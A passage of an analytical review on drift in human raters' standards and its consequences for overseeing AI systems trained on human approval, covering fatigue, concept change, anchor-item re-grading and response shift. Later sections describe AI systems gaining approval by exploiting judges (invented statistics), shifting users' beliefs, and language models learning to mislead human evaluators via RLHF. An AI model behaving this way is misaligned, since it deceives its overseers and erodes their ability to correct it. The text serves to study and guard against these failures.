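A decline within a session is much better evidence when each item has a known correct answer, as in the image-labelling data in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Accuracy fell sharply between the two halves of a session for 18 workers, less than 1% of the total. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures had not become harder.

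Half of those 18 workers passed the attention checks, which required at least 75% accuracy on ten planted items. The individual curves suggest that a short lapse can escape these checks. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, then deteriorated sharply and failed four of the ten checks. Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy for some 20 pictures in the middle of the session, recovered completely, and failed only one check. A session of 200 pictures has one check for every 20, so a lapse that short will include only about one.

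Comparing the two halves of a session has a similar weakness. Annotator 1004's lapse came just after the halfway point, so it counted entirely against the second half. If it had started ten pictures earlier, it would have lowered both halves about equally, and the comparison would not have shown it.

Some of the medical evidence cited in the same paper is harder to interpret. Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) had 197 radiologists read mammograms and found that specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was about 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. A tired radiologist might well raise more false alarms, but so would one who had decided to call back anyone with a doubtful image, a policy that would also catch more cancers. Specificity alone can't distinguish fatigue from a deliberate change in policy.

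Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) compared 117,402 reports drafted by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. Agreement between the two fell over the working day and recovered somewhat after the midday break, with less recovery towards the end of the week. This daily cycle suggests tiredness, although the comparison assumes that the senior staff were not drifting in the same daily pattern.

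### If everybody tires in the same way

When raters become careless independently, they make different mistakes and agree less. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers what would happen if shared working conditions pushed many raters in the same direction. Companies often hire raters through a few vendors, who may give them the same schedules, targets and distressing material. The paper proposes that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice.

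Averaging over more labels would not remove such a shift. Suppose raters give 20% of all labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer. The average preference then moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many labels the company collects. If that moves the preference from 50% to 53%, a model trained on it will, in an idealised case, give the comforting answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. The next stage of training magnifies this advantage if only a weak penalty keeps the system close to its starting point. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of producing the comforting answer rather than the other one become about 3.3 times as high.

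Agreement checks would not catch the shift either, and could even make the labels look more reliable. If two raters each independently prefer the comforting answer with probability 0.5, they agree half the time. If strain raises both probabilities to 0.65, they agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Testing the trained system against labels held back from the same raters would also miss the shift, since those labels contain it too.

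Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The standard error of an approval rate near 50% then rises from 1.6 points to about 7, which is too large to detect a 3-point shift reliably. The bias itself would be just as large if the raters' states were independent.

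All of this is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has measured how strongly preference raters' states are correlated. The paper suggests checking whether labels drift with time on the job and recent exposure to distressing prompts, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and grading rules. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test would check whether the preference for validation grows with exposure, but only the companies hold the records needed for it.

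The proposed pilot study would run 200 prompts through three versions of a public language model and measure the emotional style of the answers. This would test the measuring instrument, but the paper acknowledges that the study could not show that raters' states caused any difference. The preference labels behind those versions came partly from another AI model, GPT-4o, which makes the link to tired people even more indirect.

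### When people start to use fewer facts

The kidney-allocation study followed each person's choices in more detail than most annotation projects do. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, up to three days apart. The 404 people in the analysis came from the 1,227 who passed every attention check. The case descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including the number of dependants, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

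The six repeated cases had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the middle pair, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest, four facts favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients each time so that people would not recognise a case.

They then measured stability in two ways. *Response stability* is the share of times that a participant gave their own most common answer to a repeated case. Someone who sees a case ten times and chooses the same patient nine times scores 0.9. *Model stability* measures how consistently a person weighs the facts. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 choices in each session, then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random cases. The score is how often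 the predictions match, corrected for matches expected by chance. A person who wavers over close calls but always weighs the facts the same way will have low response stability and high model stability.

Model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Splitting the participants at the median on both measures produced four groups:

| Group | Answers | Weights | People | Number of facts used |
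|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, then fewer |
| C2 | Stable | Unstable | 49 | More than C1 at first, then fewer |
| C3 | Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| C4 | Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most of any group throughout |

The last column summarises model entropy, which is zero if one fact decides everything and at its maximum of ln 8 (about 2.08) if all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in C1 and C2, though its correlations with session number were modest (−0.23 and −0.19), and barely moved in C3. The people in C4 greatly changed the relative importance they gave the facts. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between this change and session number, but their measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never go down. Its size is therefore more informative than its growth.

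These differences affect how well a model can copy people. Models trained on each participant's own choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for C4 than for C1. A language model fine-tuned on all participants' choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it did worse for every group.

Of the changes observed, the falling entropy in C1 and C2 most resembles a mark of fatigue, but it could also come from preferences settling. A learner should give the later choices less weight than the earlier ones if the cause is fatigue, and more weight if preferences are settling.

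Some details of the design bear on this but don't settle it. Everyone in the analysis had passed all the attention checks, so gross inattention is unlikely. Up to three days passed between sessions, so ordinary tiredness had time to lift, but boredom with the task could still have built up across sessions. Slow, careful thought doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Across the whole sample, people who took longer over the repeated cases were slightly less consistent, as were those who used more facts or found the case harder.

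C3 and C4 are just as ambiguous. People who keep using many facts may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the learner should keep asking. Or they may believe that a decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look at everything, in which case the learner could follow their present choices and point out the inconsistencies.

Choices alone can't show which of these accounts is right, so Keswani and colleagues call for researchers to collect people's reasons as well. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the facts and describe how they had decided, but only once, at the end, so the answers can't show whether anyone's reasons had changed.

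### How a standard moves without a decision

The best experimental evidence on erosion comes from changing what people see. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which Harvard students judged long series of items while the researchers changed how common one kind of item was.

In the study closest to an overseer's work, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. The researchers had used scores from separate raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. A typical ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about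 4% for the last 72. The second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, but the first group did not.

The constant group judged just as many proposals, so if tiredness had caused the stricter judgments, both groups should have become stricter. Since the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, the changing mix must have caused the difference.

The same thing happened with simpler material. In the first study, 21 students decided whether each of 1,000 dots was blue or purple. As blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of the total, students began to call purplish dots blue. Another 48 students judged computer-generated faces, and called neutral faces threatening more often once threatening ones became rare.

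In one version, the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still appeared. In another, they asked some students to answer consistently and offered others an extra $10 if they were among the five most consistent participants. The request alone did not reduce the shift, which was if anything somewhat larger. Among students offered the money, the estimated shift was about 30% smaller than among those who had received no request. A memo asking the doctors to keep their standard constant is therefore unlikely to be enough.

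The effect also occurred in the opposite direction. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. The story about the doctors who got used to bluntness follows the same pattern, with the doctors calling fewer blunt answers "too blunt" as such answers become more common. The support is indirect, since 22 students looking at dots for one session are very different from a medical panel working over twelve weeks.

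Levari and colleagues take no position on whether the wider expansion of concepts such as bullying or trauma is good or bad, but they think some concepts should stay fixed. A shopper may reasonably count a speckled banana as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. That distinction depends on what each concept is for, and the researchers take it as given. As they point out, even "is this dot blue?" has no correct answer in their experiments, so the results show that the boundary moved but not where it belonged.

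### Clear cases and borderline cases

The ethics study suggests a test a company could run on its own raters. A shift in the standard mainly changes ratings of borderline items, while random answering causes errors on clear ones. The table shows how often a hypothetical rater rejects three kinds of proposal. The stricter standard multiplies the odds of rejection by about 2.7 for every proposal.

| | Clearly ethical | Borderline | Clearly unethical |
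|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Stricter standard | 5% | 73% | 99% |
| A fifth of answers given at random | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| A fifth of proposals approved unread | 1% | 40% | 79% |

Both kinds of carelessness show up as a drop in the last column. An attention check is an extremely clear case, so a rater whose standard has eroded badly can still pass every one.

The test works less well for mild fatigue. A tired rater who looks only at the most important fact will still get a case right when nearly all the facts point the same way, and will differ from a rested rater mainly on close calls. C1 and C2 may have taken this shortcut in the kidney study. In the table, it would look like a change of standard.

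The test cannot distinguish erosion from revision. Having people grade old items again would confirm that the boundary had moved, but not explain why. A board that has read new guidance on deception in research and a board that has merely stopped seeing terrible proposals could both produce exactly the second row of the table. Telling them apart requires evidence about what happened to the board, or a comparison group like the one in the experiment.

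### What happens when violations become rare

Training is supposed to make an AI system's violations rare, so if it succeeds, the overseers end up in the same position as the students on the ethics board. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 answers a week. In week 1, 300 are clear violations, 300 are borderline and 400 are fine. By week 12, training has cut the clear violations to 40, while 300 answers are still borderline. The panel always rejects clear violations and never rejects answers that are fine, but its rejection rate for borderline answers has gradually risen from 30% to 50%.

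The panel rejects 390 answers in week 1 (300 clear violations and 90 borderline answers) and 190 in week 12 (40 and 150). With an unchanged standard, it would have rejected 130 in week 12. Clear violations have fallen by 87% but rejections by only 51%, so the system looks less improved than it is. Borderline answers have also risen from 23% of rejections to 79%, so the system now learns mostly to avoid material that the panel used to accept more often than not. If it does, borderline answers become rarer as well, and the boundary may move again.

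A stricter standard could also be the right response. Once a hospital has stopped operating on the wrong patient, it makes sense to worry about smaller mistakes. A panel might decide to raise its standard for the same reason, and its rejection figures would look the same as if the standard had shifted by error.

The direction of the shift depends on whether overseers get feedback on their judgements. In visual search tasks such as screening, psychologists had long found the opposite effect, that when targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) set out to explain the conflict in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, again with coloured dots. When targets were rare, people who were told after each answer whether it was right became less likely to call an ambiguous dot a target, while people without that feedback became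 more likely to. In later work on identifying abnormal blood cells, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe explain that feedback works partly by telling people how common the targets are.

An AI company therefore can't assume that its overseers will become stricter as violations disappear. Reviewers who get regular feedback may start to let doubtful answers through, which is more dangerous than being too strict if some of those answers are harmful. Feedback also requires an answer key. The experimenter can draw the line between blue and purple dots, but somebody must first decide which grades for blunt medical advice are correct. If the key is based on the week 1 grades, feedback would reverse any genuine revision in the doctors' standards along with any erosion.

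Not everybody shows the effect. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Ammalainen and Eppinger, cites work from 2022 in which people who saw fewer overweight bodies began to judge some average bodies as overweight, but also a 2023 study in which some people, particularly older adults, were not susceptible. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) cites findings that social context affects whether the shift appears. It also reports that a standard AI model for learning from sequences shifted the other way, towards the category that had become common. Replacing human graders with an AI grader might therefore reverse the direction of this kind of drift without removing it.

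### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Overseers of AI agents often approve actions instead of grading answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The program asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in over 40%. A second measurement can change how this difference is interpreted.

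Taken alone, this looks like erosion, in which people tire of approving every step and stop checking after weeks without a problem. But experienced users also interrupted the program more often while it worked. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the program starts until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic infers that people switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the difference less weight, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

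The second measurement is evidence against the simplest account of complacency, in which people stop paying attention altogether and both kinds of intervention decline. It is weaker evidence on whether oversight remained as good. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users who wanted it from the start but took a while to change the default setting. Some of the increase in interruptions may come from harder tasks, which need more human input however watchful the user is. Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

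People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had enough help to continue alone. Somebody who interrupts out of impatience is not necessarily checking for mistakes. The published breakdown does not separate new users from experienced ones, so we can't tell from it which kind of interruption became more common.

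The trend also depends on the unit of measurement. Interruptions per turn rose by a factor of 1.8, but if experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, interruptions per action would have fallen by 10%. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the program's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Either a better program or users who trust it too much could lead to fewer interventions.

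The experienced group may also have been more relaxed about automatic approval from the beginning, because people who disliked the program or never trusted it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Following the same people over time, instead of comparing new users with experienced ones, would remove that problem. Even then, neither rate would measure how many of the program's mistakes users caught. A user who interrupts nine turns in a hundred may be stopping nearly every serious error or missing all of them. To find out, somebody would have to go through the sessions and identify the errors independently.

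## What can re-grading old items show?

When a panel's average grade changes over twelve weeks, the answers, the panel, or both may have changed. Re-grading some of the old answers can separate these possibilities, because stored answers don't change. In the example of the doctors, the type of question and the quality of the medical content stayed the same by assumption. Nobody can assume this of a real system, because training keeps changing its answers.

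### The anchor-item method

An *anchor item* is an item that judges grade again later to reveal any change in the judges. To use anchor items, a company saves a random sample of answers from week 1 and their grades. In week 12, it removes anything that gives away the old answers' age, such as a date or the name of the model, and mixes them with that week's new answers. The panel grades the whole batch without knowing which answers are old. The company then compares the two grades of each old answer.

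Suppose the panel grades answers from 0 to 10. In week 1, it gives a set of answers an average of 6.0. In week 12, it re-grades those answers at an average of 5.0 and gives new answers an average of 7.0. The ordinary record shows an improvement of 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 point, but that comparison mixes two standards, because the panel has become one point stricter about the same answers. By the week 12 standard, the system has improved by 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0 points.

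The company could also measure the improvement by the week 1 standard. If the panel has become one point stricter about everything, the week 1 panel would have given the new answers 8.0, and the improvement is again 2.0. But the panel may have become two points stricter about long answers only. If half the old answers were long, their average would still have dropped by 1.0. If all the new answers are long, the week 1 panel would have given them 9.0, an improvement of 3.0. The size of the improvement can therefore depend on which standard the company uses.

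People grade inconsistently even when their standard hasn't changed, as the repeated cases in the kidney-allocation study showed. Hidden repeats within the same week measure this inconsistency. If the differences between the two grades of each answer have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 anchor items are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.4 points. A doctor who recognises an answer may also repeat the old grade from memory, which would hide a real change. The company can reduce this risk by giving each old answer to a randomly chosen panel member who hasn't seen it.

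### Trend scoring

Testing organisations have the same problem when they reuse a question that candidates answer in their own words. If this year's raters are stricter than last year's, this year's candidates will look worse than they are. The usual check is *trend scoring*, in which the new raters rescore a sample of the old papers. ETS, a large American testing organisation, has published several reports on how to analyse the results. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that two common statistics, the rate of exact agreement and the t-test for a change in the average score, can both be misleading.

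The trouble is that organisations often take an equal number of old items from each score category, but then analyse the sample as if they had drawn it at random. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers deserve approval, and that a panel judges any answer correctly 90% of the time in both week 1 and week 12. In week 1 it approves 820 answers (810 good and 10 bad) and rejects 180 (90 good and 90 bad). In week 12 a company picks 100 of the approved answers and 100 of the rejected ones for the panel to re-grade. On average, the panel approves 89 of the answers it approved before and 50 of those it rejected, because half of the rejections were mistakes. Approval in the sample rises from 50% to about 70%, although the panel hasn't changed.

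Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 82% and 18%, brings the approval rate back to 82%. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess found that this kind of reweighting corrects the expected values but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for how the papers were selected, and found that only the second was effective. The same problem can arise when a computer program does either round of scoring, so a company that uses an AI grader has to allow for it too.

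### Following each rater's severity

An average can hide one doctor who became stricter and another who became more lenient. Examiners separate raters with *Rasch models*, in which a score depends on the difference between the candidate's ability and the rater's severity. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets severity change over time. The log-odds that a rater gives an essay score k rather than k − 1 on day t are

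1.7 × (θ − β_t − d_k)

Here θ is the writer's ability, β_t is the rater's severity on day t, and d_k describes how reluctant the rater is to move up to score k. The model assumes that each day's severity is close to the previous day's, with a typical step of size σ. It estimates σ for each rater, and a large σ means that the rater's severity drifts a lot.

Uto tested the model on 134 student essays, which ten ordinary raters graded over four days. Five other raters graded the same essays under instructions. Uto told one to become stricter every day, and the model's estimate of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32. Uto told another to become more lenient, and the estimate fell from 0.73 to −0.03. A third was told to alternate. These three raters had σ values between 0.33 and 0.72, while eight of the ten ordinary raters had values below 0.2. The test is convincing because Uto had ordered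 the drift and could check the estimates against it.

The method worked partly because each rater received the essays in a different random order, so an essay that one rater graded on the first day might reach another on the last. A panel that grades each week's answers only in that week has no such link between weeks, but anchor items can supply one. If every doctor becomes one unit stricter and every new answer is one unit better, θ − β_t stays the same, and so do the grades. Without anchor items, the model would have to divide the change between the doctors and the answers according to its initial assumptions, including that ability follows the same distribution throughout, which is wrong for a system that is improving.

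### Identical performances in a clinical exam

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) used data from a real exam at Keele University's medical school. Third-year students visited a series of stations, where examiners watched them carry out clinical tasks and gave them between 6 and 27 points. Between live students, some examiners also scored films of other students. Some examiners saw a given film early in the session and others saw it late, so the study could compare early and late scores without anyone scoring a film twice.

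Examiners gave the films 19.9 points on average when they saw them among their first eight performances and 18.6 when they saw them later. The difference of 1.3 points is small, at 6.2% of the scale, but almost a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for it to change the result. Since the films were identical, the students can't have caused the difference.

Scores in the ordinary exam record fell by 0.06 points with each place in the sequence, but this could have been chance, so the record did not establish any drift. Yeates and colleagues think that differences between students may have hidden a small change in the examiners, but they call their finding somewhat tentative because the two analyses gave different results. The examiners also knew when they were scoring a film. In earlier studies of similar exams, examiners became more lenient in one and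 stricter in another, so an organisation would have to measure its own drift before correcting for it.

The films don't show why the examiners became stricter. Yeates and colleagues suggest that the examiners may have become tired, developed a better idea of what to expect, or grown more confident about giving low marks. The early scores are probably more trustworthy if the examiners were tired, but the later scores may be better if they needed a few students to learn what a good performance looked like.

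An anchor item's grade can also depend on the other answers the panel grades with it. Yeates and colleagues cite three experiments in which examiners marked a performance lower after good ones and higher after poor ones, although they found no such effect in their own exam. The old and new answers an AI panel grades may differ much more in quality than medical students' performances do, so an old answer could lose a point only because it is graded among better ones. The company can check this by putting some anchor items in a batch that contains only old answers. If their grades return to 6.0, the one-point fall was a contrast effect.

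### Three ways a standard can move

A fall from 6.0 to 5.0 also doesn't show what changed in the panel's standard. The best vocabulary for describing such changes comes from health research, where patients rate their own pain or quality of life before and after treatment. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term *response shift* to a 1979 study of a course that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves more dogmatic afterwards, even though interviews suggested that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the participants' standard for dogmatism had changed. Sprangers and Schwartz later described three forms of such change.

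*Recalibration* is a change in what each score means to the rater. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may, after a kidney stone, rate the same pain at 3, because their idea of the worst pain imaginable has changed. An overseer who recalibrates still values the same qualities in an answer, but gives a 5 to answers they used to give a 6.

*Reprioritisation* is a change in how much weight people give to different criteria. After an accident that causes permanent disability, a person's relationships may become more important to their quality of life than their physical abilities. A panel of doctors might similarly come to care more about accuracy and less about tone.

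*Reconceptualisation* means the concept itself changed. After a period of depression, a person may begin to count exhaustion as part of their mental health. A panel might decide that a good medical answer has to say when to see a doctor, a requirement it had never considered before.

These changes leave different patterns in the re-graded answers. In the table, the panel's week 1 grade is the average of accuracy and tone, and all three old answers received 6.0. Recalibration takes one point off every answer. Reprioritisation gives accuracy 80% of the weight. Reconceptualisation takes 1.5 points off the first and third answers because they don't include advice on when to see a doctor.

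| Old answer | Week 1 | Recalibration | Reprioritisation | Reconceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 8, tone 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy 4, tone 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy 6, tone 6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Somebody who looked only at the averages would miss the reprioritisation and couldn't tell the other two changes apart. The company therefore needs anchor items with different strengths and weaknesses, and has to compare them one by one. Reconceptualisation is the hardest to recognise, because somebody has to read the answers that lost points and work out what they lack.

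### Measuring a shift without anchors

Health researchers can't store a patient's pain and present it again after treatment, so they need other methods. The closest to an anchor item is a written description of a hypothetical patient's health, which patients rate at two times. In the more common *then-test*, patients rate their present state after treatment, then re-rate their state before treatment using their present standards.

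For example, a patient rates their fatigue at 5 before chemotherapy and 6 afterwards, then re-rates the earlier fatigue at 3. The recorded increase is 1 point, but by the patient's present standard it is 3 points. Researchers attribute the 2-point difference between the original rating and the then-test to recalibration. The arithmetic is the same as for anchor items, but the patient re-rates a remembered state instead of a stored answer.

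This reliance on memory is the method's main weakness. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list several other explanations for a difference between the two ratings. Patients may misremember how they felt. They may exaggerate how bad things were to justify the effort of treatment, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. They may also rely on an *implicit theory of change*, inferring how they must have felt before from how they feel now. As Vanier and colleagues explain, people who expect a course to improve a skill may conclude that they used to be worse at it, even if they haven't improved.

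A doctor who tries to remember how she would have graded an answer eleven weeks ago faces the same difficulty. If she believes she has learned a lot since then, she may describe her earlier standard as more naive than it was. Anchor items avoid this because the answer and its original grade are both on file. But interviews about why the panel changed still depend on the doctors' memories and their beliefs about themselves.

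*Structural equation models* don't ask anyone to remember. They use several ratings that reflect the same underlying quality and look for one that moves differently from the others. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, write the average rating as

μ = τ + λκ

The ratings share a quality whose average level is κ. The loading λ is how strongly a rating depends on that quality, and the intercept τ is the expected rating when that quality is zero.

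Researchers first find a model that fits the ratings at both times. They then hold each intercept and loading equal across the two times. If the model then fits much worse, they release these constraints one at a time to find which values changed. A changed intercept indicates recalibration, and a larger or smaller loading indicates reprioritisation. A loading that becomes zero, or stops being zero, indicates reconceptualisation. Finally, they compare κ at the two times to see how much the underlying quality changed.

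A company could apply this to a panel that gives separate marks for accuracy, clarity and tone. Suppose accuracy and clarity each rise by 1 point over twelve weeks, while tone falls by half a point. If all the loadings equal 1, the model implies that the answers' general quality rose by 1 point and the intercept for tone fell by 1.5, so the panel apparently became stricter about tone. But the same marks would appear if the panel hadn't changed and the system's tone had become worse. The method also works only if most of the ratings kept their meaning. If the panel became a point stricter about all three qualities, the change would appear in the model as a fall in quality instead.

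Verdam and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in health research. If patients' ratings of pain fall more than their other symptoms, they may have got used to the pain or taken painkillers. The model shows what changed, but "it does not imply that we also know *how* it occurs". Sébille and colleagues likewise say that a mismatch between the recorded change and the real one is necessary but not sufficient for a response shift. Anchor items, however, rule out the equivalent of painkillers, because the tone of a stored answer can't change.

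Even a well-established response shift can have different causes. Vanier and colleagues mention both personal growth after trauma and *adaptive preferences*, where people unconsciously change what they want to suit the options they have. A patient who rates poor health more highly than before may have found new sources of meaning, or may have stopped hoping for more.

### How often researchers find shifts

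*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (87%) detected a response shift. *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies* (Ortega-Gómez, Vicente-Galindo and colleagues, 2022) found a response shift in 76 of 107 articles (71%). Both figures overstate how common shifts are, because most studies look for many shifts at once.

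The 150 studies tested for 4,868 possible shifts, about 32 each, and detected 793 (16%). A study that makes 32 independent tests at the usual 5% level has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm, so the share of studies that find a shift is a poor guide to how often standards move. Still, chance can't easily explain all the results, since 16% is well above 5%. The shifts were mostly small, with typical recalibration effects between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations and effects of the other two kinds rarely above 0.15.

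The choice of method also seems to affect how often recalibration is detected. The then-test detected it in 39% of attempts, and structural equation models in 16%. The methods were applied to different patients and questionnaires, so the gap doesn't prove that the then-test produces false alarms. But we would expect such a gap if patients' memories and theories about themselves were creating some of the shifts.

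### When grading teaches people what they want

Some changes in a standard come from grading itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched nine professionals use a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their marks.

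The participants needed criteria to grade, but could only find out what their criteria were by grading. Five of them wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, which is a form of reconceptualisation. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. This resembles recalibration. Another participant was unsure how to treat names from hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

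Later work found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 practitioners to refine an AI's scores for patient records, essays, product listings or CVs. The participants discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. On this evidence, the first grades in a project may be the least considered.

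The competing explanation is that graders merely fit their criteria to the outputs in front of them. Shankar and colleagues write that participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". The two people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it excluded useful answers, or they may have seen that the model kept breaking it and lowered their expectations.

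*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for both readings. Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten members of the public and five AI models wrote criteria for answers to questions about nutrition or maths teaching. They wrote them after reading the question, then revised them after seeing three AI answers. The revised criteria converged on features of those answers, as the rival reading predicts. But the experts also added criteria in response to errors, and the members of the public in response to gaps, so these people weren't just accepting what they saw. The AI models did neither, and Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could produce criteria that fit flawed answers too closely.

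All the participants saw the same three answers to each question, so the study can't show whether different answers would have led them to different criteria. A comparison with judges who had seen other outputs, or none, would help answer this. Re-grading would not help, because if a participant who once rejected an output with two proper nouns out of three now accepts it, both readings predict that change.

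Checking for consistency may also discourage people from revising their standards. One participant in the 2024 study twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to match earlier grades. Doctors who know that their week 12 grades will be compared with their week 1 grades might do the same, and the anchor items would then show less change than there really was. The company should therefore tell the panel that it wants their present judgment, even if it differs from their earlier grades.

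### One measurement, two possible corrections

In the earlier notation, where s is the right judgment and b is overseer error, re-grading an old answer x in week 12 estimates

[s_12(x) − s_1(x)] + [b_12(x) − b_1(x)]

Because x is the same in both weeks, changes in the system's answers can't affect the result. But s and b still appear only as a sum, so a one-point fall could be a 1.5-point drop from revised standards, partly offset by half a point of new leniency. With enough well-chosen anchor items, the company can learn how much the panel changed and in what respect, but not whether the change was right.

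ETS can treat drift as a fault because trend scoring exists to keep scores comparable between occasions. The company has no such rule for its panel. If the panel revised its standard for good reason, the company should lower the week 1 grades by a point before it trains on the whole record. If the panel is in error, the company should instead raise the week 12 grades by a point. Either correction makes the grades consistent and gives an improvement of 2.0 points.

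This choice makes no difference to a system that learns only from comparisons between answers from the same week, because moving every grade by a point leaves their order unchanged. Reprioritisation does change the order. In week 1, the panel in the table gave the same grade to the accurate but blunt answer and the gentle but inaccurate one. In week 12, it gave the accurate one 7.2 and the gentle one 4.8. The company has measured the new preference precisely, but still has to decide whether to train the system on it.

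## How can one tell whether the supervised system caused the change?

Re-grading old answers can show how much a panel has changed, but the cause could be new research, fatigue, or the AI system whose answers the panel has been reading. The system should be checked separately because training on approval rewards anything that raises approval, including a change in the judges. A company can test for the system's influence by showing its answers to some judges and not to others.

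### Why approval can rise without better answers

A grade doesn't show why the judge approved an answer, so a convincing wrong answer has the same effect on training as a correct one. Training also reinforces an approved answer that makes the judge easier to please later, even if nobody intended that effect and the system didn't plan it.

A system can gain approval by exploiting a judge's weakness without changing the judge. A doctor who trusts precise figures may approve an answer with invented statistics in both week 1 and week 12. If training produces more such answers, approval rises even though the doctor hasn't changed, and the doctor's grades on anchor items stay the same. If the doctor instead gets used to blunt answers, the grades of old answers will change too.

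A system can gain by changing its judge if it collects approval over a long enough period. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a believer in conspiracy theories. His first exposure loses the system 100 points because he dislikes it, but each later one earns 100 points because he has been converted. The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Training over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. For example, a system trained only on the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, because the reader's later loss of trust doesn't affect its score.

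The forum post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes an assistant that predicts its user's wishes better once it has narrowed their tastes to burgers and fries. A commenter objected that such systems don't always make people more predictable, and distinguished influence that training rewards from influence that is a side effect, as when television changed people's habits. If the doctors approve of bluntness only because they see so much of it, that is a side effect, and a better reward won't help unless it also makes blunt answers rarer.

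### Training that fooled human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For question answering, they tried two rewards, one learned from people's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other from users' votes on a public site that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which resembled how people checked programs.

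Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten. The researchers had reliable answer keys because several people without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

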